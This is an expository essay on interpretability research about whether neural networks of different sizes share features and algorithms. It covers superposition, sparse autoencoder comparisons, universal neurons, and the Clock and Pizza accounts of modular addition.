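Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, conjectured that as networks improve, their features first become clearer and eventually become alien to people. Hubinger (2019) described this conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after discussions with Olah, who confirmed in a comment on the post that the description was fairly accurate.

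Very simple models, such as a linear regression with a few coefficients, are easy to understand. Olah thinks somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled substitutes. For example, a weak network for recognizing dogs might use a mixture of fur, grass and brown patches where a better one has a real dog-head detector. Olah expects features to keep getting clearer until networks reach roughly human performance, and then to stay well defined but become increasingly unfamiliar.

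His evidence for the first half is that better image networks seemed to have clearer features, and that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet. But InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) is more accurate than AlexNet with far fewer weights, so that example concerns capability rather than size. Width alone doesn't seem to have the predicted effect either, since Casper and colleagues found no consistent difference between narrow and wide networks on their rough measure of interpretability.

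In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan found the evidence weak. He argued that without knowing how an image classifier constructs its concepts, it's hard to be confident that they are as close to human ones as they may appear. He also pointed out that images generated to activate a neuron as strongly as possible can look bizarre when the search is unrestricted, which suggests that people may misjudge what the neuron represents.

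Olah offered what he called wild speculation about the second half. When a commenter asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any person, Olah guessed that it has abstractions human players lack, though he hoped people could learn them with effort. He added that ordinary image classifiers also contain features he hadn't anticipated, and that studying them had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. So some features may seem alien only because most people have had no reason to learn them.

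### Superposition

A network can have a feature without having a neuron for it. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars from windows positioned above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is an example of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. This works here because photographs rarely show a dog and a car together, so later layers can usually distinguish the two.

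Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features, with the directions (1, 0) for dog, (−0.5, 0.87) for car and (−0.5, −0.87) for tree. These directions are 120 degrees apart. A photograph of a dog gives the activations (1, 0). To read off a feature, a later neuron multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds the products. The result is 1 for dog and −0.5 for car and tree. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so all three readings are correct. If a photograph shows both a dog and a car, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the result is 0.5 instead of 1 for both features.

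This interference is weaker in wide layers. Two random directions in a layer of n neurons typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.14 for 50 neurons and 0.014 for 5,000. If 20 other features are active, their combined interference with the dog feature is about √(20/n), or 0.63 in the narrow layer and 0.06 in the wide one. A large network therefore has room for rare features that a small one would have to leave out. It can also give a separate neuron to a feature that a small network spreads across several neurons. Comparing individual neurons would then reveal the feature only in the large network, even though both networks have it.

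### One dog feature or several breeds

A larger network may also divide a feature into several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Where a small network has a single "dog" feature, a large one might have separate features for huskies, poodles and beagles.

Suppose half the photographs show dogs, divided equally among these three breeds, and each feature is 1 when its subject is present and 0 otherwise. Then

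dog = husky + poodle + beagle

and a linear regression can predict the small network's feature perfectly from the large network's three. In the other direction, R² is only 0.2, because "dog" doesn't reveal the breed. The correlation between "dog" and any one breed is √0.2, or about 0.45. A researcher who pairs features one to one and requires a correlation of at least 0.5 would conclude that the small network's dog feature has no counterpart, although the large network contains all of it.

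Here the large network has a finer version of the small network's representation, and later layers can recover "dog" by adding the three features. The large network's representation would be better described as new if no combination of its features reproduced the small network's feature. For example, the small network's "dog" feature might respond to anything that looks like fur, including shaggy rugs, and no sum of breed features would do that.

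The small network might also encode breeds weakly, along directions that it stores in superposition. If so, splitting would only strengthen a distinction that the small network already encodes. A researcher can check this by training a simple classifier to tell the breeds apart using only the small network's activations.

### Probing language models of seven sizes

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues used classifiers of this kind, called probes, to follow features across seven Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They tested whether probes could use a layer's neurons to detect more than 100 features of the text, in ten categories. These features included being in French, being Python code and containing the compound "social security".

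Each probe could use at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron tracks the feature, and if it takes many neurons, the model spreads the feature out. The researchers scored probes by combining precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Such scores can reveal splitting. Suppose a probe for "dog" is tested on photographs of ten equally common breeds. If the best single neuron responds only to poodles, precision is 1, recall is 0.1 and F1 is 0.18. With k = 10, the probe can use one neuron for each breed, and F1 rises to 1. Gurnee and colleagues give a similar example from language, in which a neuron with high precision but low recall for French may respond only to French nouns.

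Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but not every feature followed this trend. Some had a dedicated neuron only in larger models, and others split into finer features. Many stayed the same or appeared somewhat randomly. The average trend gives modest support to the first half of Olah's conjecture, because a feature is easier to identify if it occupies only a few neurons. But Gurnee and colleagues caution that their methods can't conclusively show that a neuron responds to only one thing. The models are also much too weak to test whether features become alien above human performance.

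The study had only one model of each size, so it couldn't separate the effect of size from that of the random seed. A neuron for French text that exists in one model but not in the next smaller one might also be missing from another model of the larger size trained with a different seed.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured how much the seed matters. They ran five copies of the language model GPT-2, which differed only in their seed, on the same 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they looked for the neuron with the most similar activations anywhere in each of the other four.

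A search through tens of thousands of neurons will always find some correlation. To correct for this, they randomly rotated the other copies' layers, which replaces the neurons with arbitrary mixtures of them, and searched again:

excess correlation = average over the other four copies of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. They also applied the method to a smaller version of GPT-2 and to Pythia-160m.

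| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.3% |

GPT-2 medium has a lower share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small, but size is probably not the reason. Pythia-160m has as many neurons as GPT-2 small, but its share matches GPT-2 medium's.

More than 95% of neurons therefore have no close counterpart even in a model of the same design, trained on the same data. Gurnee and colleagues chose this comparison because a new seed is presumably the smallest possible change, so the share of neurons with close counterparts is a rough upper limit for models that differ more. If a small and a large model shared only 1% of their neurons, it would hardly be evidence that size had changed anything.

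The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to words beginning with a certain letter, some to medical text, and others to a comma just before the current word. They were mostly inactive but occasionally activated strongly, as expected of neurons that each detect a single thing. The activations of the other neurons typically followed a bell curve. This fits the idea that most neurons carry mixtures of features, since a given mixture is unlikely to recur in another model even if every feature in it does.

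Universal neurons are few, but they seem to matter more than other neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that setting their outputs to zero changed the models' predictions considerably, especially in early layers, while doing the same to other neurons had little effect. More neurons became universal as training went on, and most of them stayed universal.

### Comparing sparse autoencoders

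Because most neurons seem to carry mixtures, researchers try to separate the features before comparing models. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction of dictionary entry i, and aᵢ is its activation, which is zero for most entries on any given input. Training reduces the reconstruction error while limiting how many entries can be active at once. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Ideally, each entry is one feature, so a dog network's dictionary might have an entry for floppy ears and another for poodles.

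Two models' dictionaries list their entries in different orders, and the directions have different numbers of components if the layers differ in width. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore first ran the same text through both models and paired each entry with the one in the other dictionary whose activations correlated with it most. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no word in common among the five tokens that activated each entry most strongly, and pairs in which several entries had the same partner. They then compared the dictionaries' geometry, checking, for example, whether entries that point in similar directions in one model have partners that do so in the other.

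A measure based on canonical correlation reached 0.70 between a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights and a middle layer of the version with 9 billion, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between entries, gave only 0.195, though random pairings scored almost zero. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two models and found peaks of 0.73 and 0.22 on the same two measures, again in the middle layers. On the first measure, early layers scored about 0.35 and the last layer of the larger model about 0.37.

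The two measures give different scores because only canonical correlation allows for linear maps. The paired features therefore seem to have related but clearly different arrangements. Son and colleagues conclude that researchers could build tools on the smaller model and use them unchanged on the larger one. Their results don't support using the tools unchanged, because the higher score depends on linear maps between the models, and the tools would need those maps too.

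In a control experiment, Lan and colleagues compared a trained Pythia model with a version whose weights they had randomized and found little similarity, so the scores don't simply reflect the text that both models read. The result also isn't circular, because choosing pairs by the words that activate them doesn't guarantee that their directions will have similar geometry. But the scores cover only the pairs that survived the filters, typically about 20%.

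The share of surviving pairs also depends heavily on the autoencoders. Lan and colleagues usually kept 20% to 30% of the pairs with publicly available autoencoders, some of which were trained on about 8 billion tokens. They kept only 2% to 4% with autoencoders they trained themselves on 100 million tokens, and they attribute the drop to the quality of the autoencoders.

### One dictionary for several models

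Two projects from 2026 avoid the pairing problem by training a single dictionary for several models. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) trained maps that bring the activations of four language models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights each, into a common space. They then trained one sparse autoencoder in that space, with 32,768 entries, of which 32 are active at a time.

When two of the models read the same text, they activated many of the same entries. On average, the shared entries made up about 0.6 of all distinct entries across the two lists. That corresponds to sharing 24 of each list's 32 entries, while two random lists would share almost none.

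Kim and colleagues also checked whether features respond to the same texts in different models. For each of 590 candidate features, they compared the texts that activated it most strongly in each model, and the median overlap was 0.569. If the two lists in each comparison are equally long, they share about 73% of their texts at the median. But the candidates make up only 1.8% of the dictionary, and Kim and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. If they favoured features that already looked consistent, the median for the whole dictionary could be much lower. The two features they present in detail, for numbers and nationalities, have overlaps of 0.85 and 0.82, both in the top tenth of the candidates. They say they picked these from a high-overlap group.

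They also excluded five of the nine candidate models, including Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights and Mistral with 7 billion, because they failed a preliminary test of whether a linear map could match their activations to those of a reference model. For the rest, training rewarded the maps for giving different models similar values on the same text, so some of the agreement comes from the training method.

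Kim and colleagues got more informative results from OLMo, a model with 7.3 billion weights that they added later. They trained new maps to align OLMo with the other models but left the dictionary unchanged. OLMo's overlap with SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion weights, was 0.602, about the same as between the original models. So the dictionary described OLMo about as consistently as it described the original models, even though OLMo is more than four times as large as SmolLM2 and wasn't used to create the dictionary.

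Larger models may still contain much that the common space leaves out. When Kim and colleagues mapped activations into the space and back, they recovered 98% of the variation for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights but only 59% for one with 14 billion. Some loss was unavoidable because the common space has fewer dimensions than the larger model's layer, and the experiment doesn't show what the missing part represents.

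In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four models from different families, each with about 1 billion weights. It explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate dictionaries did. An entry's activations in different models correlated 1.8 times as strongly as those of entries paired between separate dictionaries. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training also encouraged this agreement. But they didn't directly train entries to have the same meaning in every model, and they found that written descriptions of the entries carried over from one model to another.

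The four models are about the same size, so this experiment can't show what happens as models grow. But one of them is a Gemma 3 model, and a Gemma 3 model of a different size failed Kim and colleagues' preliminary test. Because the sizes differ, the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a model can fail to match by one method and share many features with other models by another.

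### Different features from the same activations

A mismatch between two networks' dictionaries may not reflect a difference between the networks, because sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different seeds can learn different features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries for the same language model, Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

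An autoencoder is itself a small neural network, and two autoencoders that reconstruct equally well can have different features, just as two equally accurate dog detectors can. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of data from the smaller Gemma 2 model and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference autoencoder's, but only 2% of the features strictly matched, compared with 29% with 50 million tokens.

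Ghosh and colleagues also proved that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will eventually have the same features if several conditions hold. The most demanding is identifiability, which requires all the best possible dictionaries to contain the same features, though possibly in a different order. If two different dictionaries are equally good, more data won't determine which one training finds.

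To find which features recur, Lim and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 8,192 entries, each from a different random seed, on one layer of Pythia-70m. They called a feature stable if both other dictionaries had an entry pointing in a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). After a billion tokens of training, about 64% of features were stable when 64 entries could be active at a time, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. The layer has only 512 neurons, so with 256 active entries many different dictionaries can probably reproduce its activations well. All the runs used the same data in the same order, which probably made the features easier to match.

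Features were more stable if other entries in the same dictionary pointed in similar directions. The researchers had expected isolated features to be the most stable, because they assumed every dictionary would have to include them. Given one stable and one unstable feature, one can identify the stable one about 82% of the time from similarity to other entries alone, compared with 61% from how often each feature is active. Combining six such measures raises the figure to 87%. A formula fitted to Pythia-70m also worked well on Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights. Entries for huskies, poodles and beagles would probably point in similar directions, so dog breed features might be among the more stable ones.

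Lim and colleagues tested whether crowded features match only because there are so many similar directions to choose from, which could pair a husky entry in one dictionary with a malamute entry in another. They compared activations and found that matched entries were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. The second-best matches had a median correlation of 0.03 or less.

The unstable features may not be pure noise. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that these features contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small sets of dimensions that recur across seeds. For example, one dictionary might divide dogs into "husky" and "poodle", while another might describe much the same variation with "large dog" and "curly coat".

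### What a mismatch between two models can prove

Suppose the large dog network's dictionary has a poodle entry and the small network's dictionary has no match. The mismatch alone doesn't prove that the small network lacks a poodle feature, because its autoencoder may have missed the feature, merged it with "dog" or divided the breeds along different lines.

Before attributing a mismatch to size, researchers need to know how much mismatch to expect between networks of the same size. If two dictionaries for the same network share 64% of their features, two identical networks with one dictionary each would match at only about 64%. A 60% match between a small and a large network would therefore be almost no evidence of a difference, but a 20% match would be evidence of one. (The 20% of pairs that survived Lan and colleagues' filters can't be compared with these figures because the criteria are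 different.) Two networks that differ only in their seed provide a second baseline, as they do for whole layers. A match between a small and a large network suggests that size matters only if it is lower than both baselines.

Even a clear shortfall wouldn't show that the small network lacks a particular feature. A linear probe tests this more directly. If a probe with access to every neuron in a layer and plenty of training examples can't tell poodles from other dogs in new photographs, the layer probably has no usable poodle direction. If the probe succeeds, the layer encodes the distinction even though the dictionary has no entry for it. To show that the network also uses the distinction, researchers would have to intervene on its activations.

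## Whether networks solve the same task by the same algorithm

Two networks that detect dogs using the same ear and snout features could still combine those features in different ways. To check, researchers would have to trace every step from the input to the answer, which is much easier in small networks trained on arithmetic. The best-studied task is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For example, 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), because 14 is 2 past 12.

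Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, which has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs. They trained the networks on 80% of the pairs and kept only the networks that also got the remaining 20% right. These networks therefore all give the same answer to every possible input, whereas two dog detectors would probably disagree on some images. The networks' exact output scores can still differ.

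### The Clock

Each network first learns an embedding for every number, a list of activations that represents it. In many of the networks, the embeddings lie on a circle. With modulus 12, the number a would be at an angle of 30° × a, so 8 would be at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 would be at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0).

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. Because the network has coordinates rather than angles, it needs the standard formulas

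cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 8 + 6, these give 0.5 and 0.87. That point is at 60°, which is the position of 2. The network then compares the point with the position of each possible answer c:

Clock score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between successive numbers, which is 30° for modulus 12. The answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

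The formulas require the network to multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other. Transformers can do this with attention, and Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found the Clock algorithm in an ordinary transformer.

### The Pizza

The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), which is inside the circle at 210°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on the same line through the centre, from 1 to 7 on the clock face. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

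A midpoint on the line for 2 can be at either 30° or 210°, and the network has to treat both the same way. Doubling the angle does this, because 2 × 30° is 60° and 2 × 210° is 420°, which is also 60°. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. If the midpoint is (x, y), the simplest version is

u = |x| − |y| = 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32

v = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = (1.18 − 0.32) / 1.41 = 0.61

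The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63°, close to the 60° position of 2. Comparing it with each answer's position gives a score of 0.69 for 2, 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 1, so the network answers 2. Real networks use more terms to get a closer approximation. In one network that Zhong and colleagues decoded in detail, 44 neurons worked on a single circle. If the doubling were exact, the output would be

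Pizza score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For 8 + 6, the factor is cos 30°, or 0.87. For 10 + 4, which also equals 2 on the clock, the factor is 0 because 10 and 4 are opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, so every answer scores 0.

Because the modulus, 59, is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite numbers cause the same difficulty. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a network only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when it had three.

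The Pizza algorithm doesn't require the network to multiply its inputs. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values directly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed at a constant value, so that it couldn't use attention to multiply. They predicted that the constant-attention network would use the Pizza algorithm. On each of that network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The Clock formula also fits fairly well because the two formulas share a factor, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for either.

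A more direct test, gradient symmetry, measures whether a small change to the first number's embedding affects a score in the same way as the same change to the second's. In the Pizza algorithm, the effects are always the same because only the average of the two embeddings matters. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the position of the other. For 8 + 6, the two gradients are 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5.

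The average cosine was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. The ordinary network is clearly not a Pizza, but it isn't a pure Clock either, because the Clock formula gives a cosine of cos(w(a − b)) for inputs a and b, which averages zero over all pairs.

Another measure, distance irrelevance, is close to 0 when the correct answer's score depends heavily on how far apart the inputs are, as in the Pizza formula, and higher when it doesn't. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

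### How size affects the choice

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention at various settings between constant and ordinary. With little attention, the networks that used circles mostly had the characteristics of the Pizza, and with more attention they had those of the Clock, with a fairly sharp change between the two.

Across widths from 32 to 512, wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. At some intermediate attention settings, a narrow network would therefore learn the Clock and a wide one the Pizza, from the same data and with the same perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network makes its ordinary layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. After several tries, they found a network of width 1,024 that had the characteristics of the Pizza even with full attention.

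Depth had a different effect. About 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their embeddings in circles, compared with 10%, 12% and 6% of the networks with two, three and four layers. The networks without circles used neither the Clock nor the Pizza. Some arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues didn't work out how these networks add. The comparison is rough because the one-layer networks varied in width while the deeper ones were all 128 wide, and because the test for a circle was strict.

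If the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms, these results are a clear counterexample to step 4 of the inference, which extends sameness from networks of equal size to networks of different sizes. Two later papers dispute that the algorithms are different.

### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks follow one general strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us split a sum modulo 12 into a sum modulo 3 and a sum modulo 4. For example, 8 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 2, so 8 + 6 equals 2 modulo 12.

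A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split in this way, but McCracken and colleagues think networks do something similar with approximate groups of numbers. They found that the total input to a first-layer neuron is usually close to a sum of two waves:

total = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The shifts φ and ψ vary between neurons. A ReLU neuron is active only when its total input is positive, which narrows the answer down to numbers near each other on one circle. Neurons with a different w narrow it down to a different group, and with enough groups, only the correct answer is in all of them. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their counts in trained networks followed this pattern.

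They also replaced the neurons of trained networks with fitted waves. Networks without attention still got every sum right, even with four layers. In transformers, the replacement worked for later layers only if the fit also allowed waves that depend on a + b.

Size affects the details. Neurons in narrow networks often mix in a second frequency, but do so less often as width increases. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use all 29 possible frequencies for modulus 59. Adding another hidden layer sharply reduces that number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

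Their description is so broad that almost any network of neurons with wave-like responses would fit it. They acknowledge that their proof that neurons pick out approximate groups works for any such neuron. They compare the strategy they describe to a standard search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could be very different implementations of that strategy. The paper describes the networks at a higher level that leaves out these differences, so it doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues' observations.

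### The same disc in both

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks have the same representations as well as general strategy. They took all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and examined the shape formed by their inputs over all possible sums.

The shape depends on the shifts φ and ψ. If they are equal in every neuron, the total can be rewritten as

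total = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

Only the two sums in brackets depend on the inputs, so every neuron is a mixture of the same two numbers. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs of inputs they fill a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons depend on all four coordinates of the two inputs, which form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In a Clock, the values at this point would form a circle, because the network would already have added the angles.

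| Shape | 8 + 6 | 10 + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle (Clock) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| Disc (Pizza) | (−0.75, −0.43) | (0, 0) |
| Torus | (−0.5, −0.87, −1, 0) | (0.5, −0.87, −0.5, 0.87) |

The three shapes are far from equivalent. Over all pairs of inputs, CKA is 0 between the circle and the disc, and about 0.71 between the disc and the torus. Linear regression can predict the disc perfectly from the torus, but predicting the torus from the disc gives an R² of only 0.5.

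Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in both kinds of transformer, including a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published. Two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in each. They found the torus only in a network without attention that concatenated the embeddings of its two inputs instead of adding them.

To check that these cases were typical, they trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly. They then measured the distance between the designs' distributions of these pairs, where 0 means identical. Transformers with constant attention were 0.02 to 0.03 from those with ordinary attention, and both were 0.17 to 0.21 from the networks with concatenated inputs.

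### The differences that remain

Zhong and colleagues' account of two separate algorithms now looks too simple. The first layers of networks with ordinary attention almost never contain the circle that we should see if those networks used a pure Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

In their own data, however, the two kinds of transformer differ. When they recalculated gradient symmetry for every combination of two inputs and an answer, the two kinds were 0.78 apart, although neither this measure nor distance irrelevance separated them in every case. They also found that some first-layer neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond partly to the sum of the inputs, as a Clock's would. They describe attention as a weak source of the multiplication that a Clock needs. Ordinary transformers therefore seem to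 use mostly the Pizza algorithm and partly the Clock algorithm.

This changes what the result about width means, but doesn't refute it. Gradient symmetry and distance irrelevance did change with width in Zhong and colleagues' networks, but probably because the networks relied on attention to multiply to different degrees, not because they switched between two unrelated methods. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues didn't vary the width of their embeddings, so their results don't show whether the disc becomes more or less common in wider networks.

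The torus is harder to count as the same kind of representation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do so because the disc is a linear projection of it, but a projection can lose information. For example, 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 are at different points on the torus but both at the centre of the disc, although their answers are 2 and 4. If a representation counts as universal whenever it is a projection of some larger one, very different representations will count as universal.

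Whether the networks are the same therefore depends on the level of description:

| Level of description | Constant and ordinary attention | Added and concatenated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Same |
| General strategy | Same | Same |
| Shape of first-layer representation | Nearly the same | Different |
| Effect of a small change to either input | Often different | Different |

The right level of description depends on what a researcher wants to know. The general strategy explains why a network uses several circles, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong takes more detail. When Zhong and colleagues left each of their two networks only one circle, the network with constant attention failed completely on inputs certain distances apart, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

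Networks can also spread the same algorithm over very different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 with various learning rules (ways of calculating and applying corrections to the weights). Every rule that led to correct answers on new sums produced the same wave-based algorithm. There was no sign of the Pizza, which is unsurprising because these networks also concatenate their inputs.

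To measure how many neurons the algorithm occupies, Sager and colleagues used the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights:

effective number of neurons = (Σⱼ aⱼ)² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

The effective number of neurons equals the full width of the layer if all neurons have equally large outgoing weights, and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. With standard training, the effective number was 154 in a layer of 256 neurons and 332 in a layer of 2,048, so an eightfold increase in width only about doubled it.

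When Sager and colleagues rescaled the corrections to be equally large for every neuron, the figures rose to 254 and 2,046. In the narrower network, accuracy on new sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. So the learning rule causes the networks to use only a small share of their neurons, and neither the task nor the width requires it.

### Other group operations

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements that meets certain conditions. Combining shuffles of a deck of cards is another, since one shuffle followed by a second amounts to a single shuffle. Researchers have disagreed about how networks learn to combine shuffles too.

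According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. This generalizes the Clock, because adding angles is equivalent to multiplying rotation matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and concluded that the networks use cosets instead. A coset is a set of related elements, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to third place. A network could identify several cosets that contain the answer and choose the one shuffle that belongs to all of them.

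McCracken and colleagues side with Stander and colleagues, whose coset explanation fits the McCracken team's account of modular addition. However, McCracken's team hasn't tested the many groups between these two cases. Wu and colleagues sought a unified explanation in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). Chughtai's and Stander's teams reached different conclusions about networks trained in the same way, so some disagreements over whether two networks share an algorithm may really be about how to interpret a single network.

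### Circuits in language models of different sizes

Nobody has decoded a whole language model as thoroughly as these small networks, but researchers can trace the circuit for a single task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues did this for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they disrupted all the other connections.

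They examined one task in most detail. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The work is done mainly by attention heads, units that each move information between words in their own way. In the model with 160 million weights, Tigges and colleagues found three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Other heads use this information to direct attention away from "John".
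3. A final group copies "Mary" to the output or makes "John" less likely.

They then measured how much each step contributed in larger models by disabling the relevant heads and comparing the damage with that from disabling every component that could affect the same point. The heads generally accounted for more than 50% of that damage, and those in the final step for more than 70%. All the models that could do the task, from 160 million weights up, used broadly the same algorithm. One difference was that the smallest model's circuit, unlike those of the larger models, had no heads that specialize in detecting duplicate words.

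The heads that carried out the steps were much less stable than the steps themselves. In the 160-million-weight model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, when other heads took over. Larger models also used more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks.

This is good evidence for the weak form of universality, in which networks share an algorithm but may implement it differently. But Tigges and colleagues looked for the smaller model's algorithm in the larger models, and where a step scored 50%, the model may also have reached the answer in other ways. All the models also came from one family and trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

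Even one model may use more than one algorithm for a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) traces circuits separately for 32 variants of four tasks, such as a version of the name task with three people instead of two. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another. A comparison between model sizes therefore has to use the same variant, or a difference between prompts may look like a difference between models.

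A circuit's location can also change abruptly with model size. Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time from three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models. On the name task, removing one head caused at least 80% of the possible damage in every Qwen2.5 model, while the Pythia models required removing two to five. That head was in the last layer of the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, but in the first layer of the models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights.

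Venkatesh attributes the concentration to a design in which several heads share part of their computation, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data. The experiment measures where a computation is concentrated and does not identify the algorithm. Because every later layer depends on the first, removing a first-layer head may disrupt much more than the circuit for one task.

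For arithmetic, the evidence from language models is mixed. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families are 52% to 82% similar in structure. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that language models can represent numbers in similar ways and still differ fundamentally in how those representations function. In models trained only on addition, the representation depended on how the text was divided into tokens. When an answer took several tokens, the model had to calculate each one modulo 1,000 and developed circular representations. When the answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation varied with the training algorithm.

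Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, so this is 8 + 6 (mod 12) again. The model first calculates 8 + 6 = 14 by ordinary addition and then converts 14 to February. It doesn't use something like the Clock or the Pizza, even though it represents the months in a circle.

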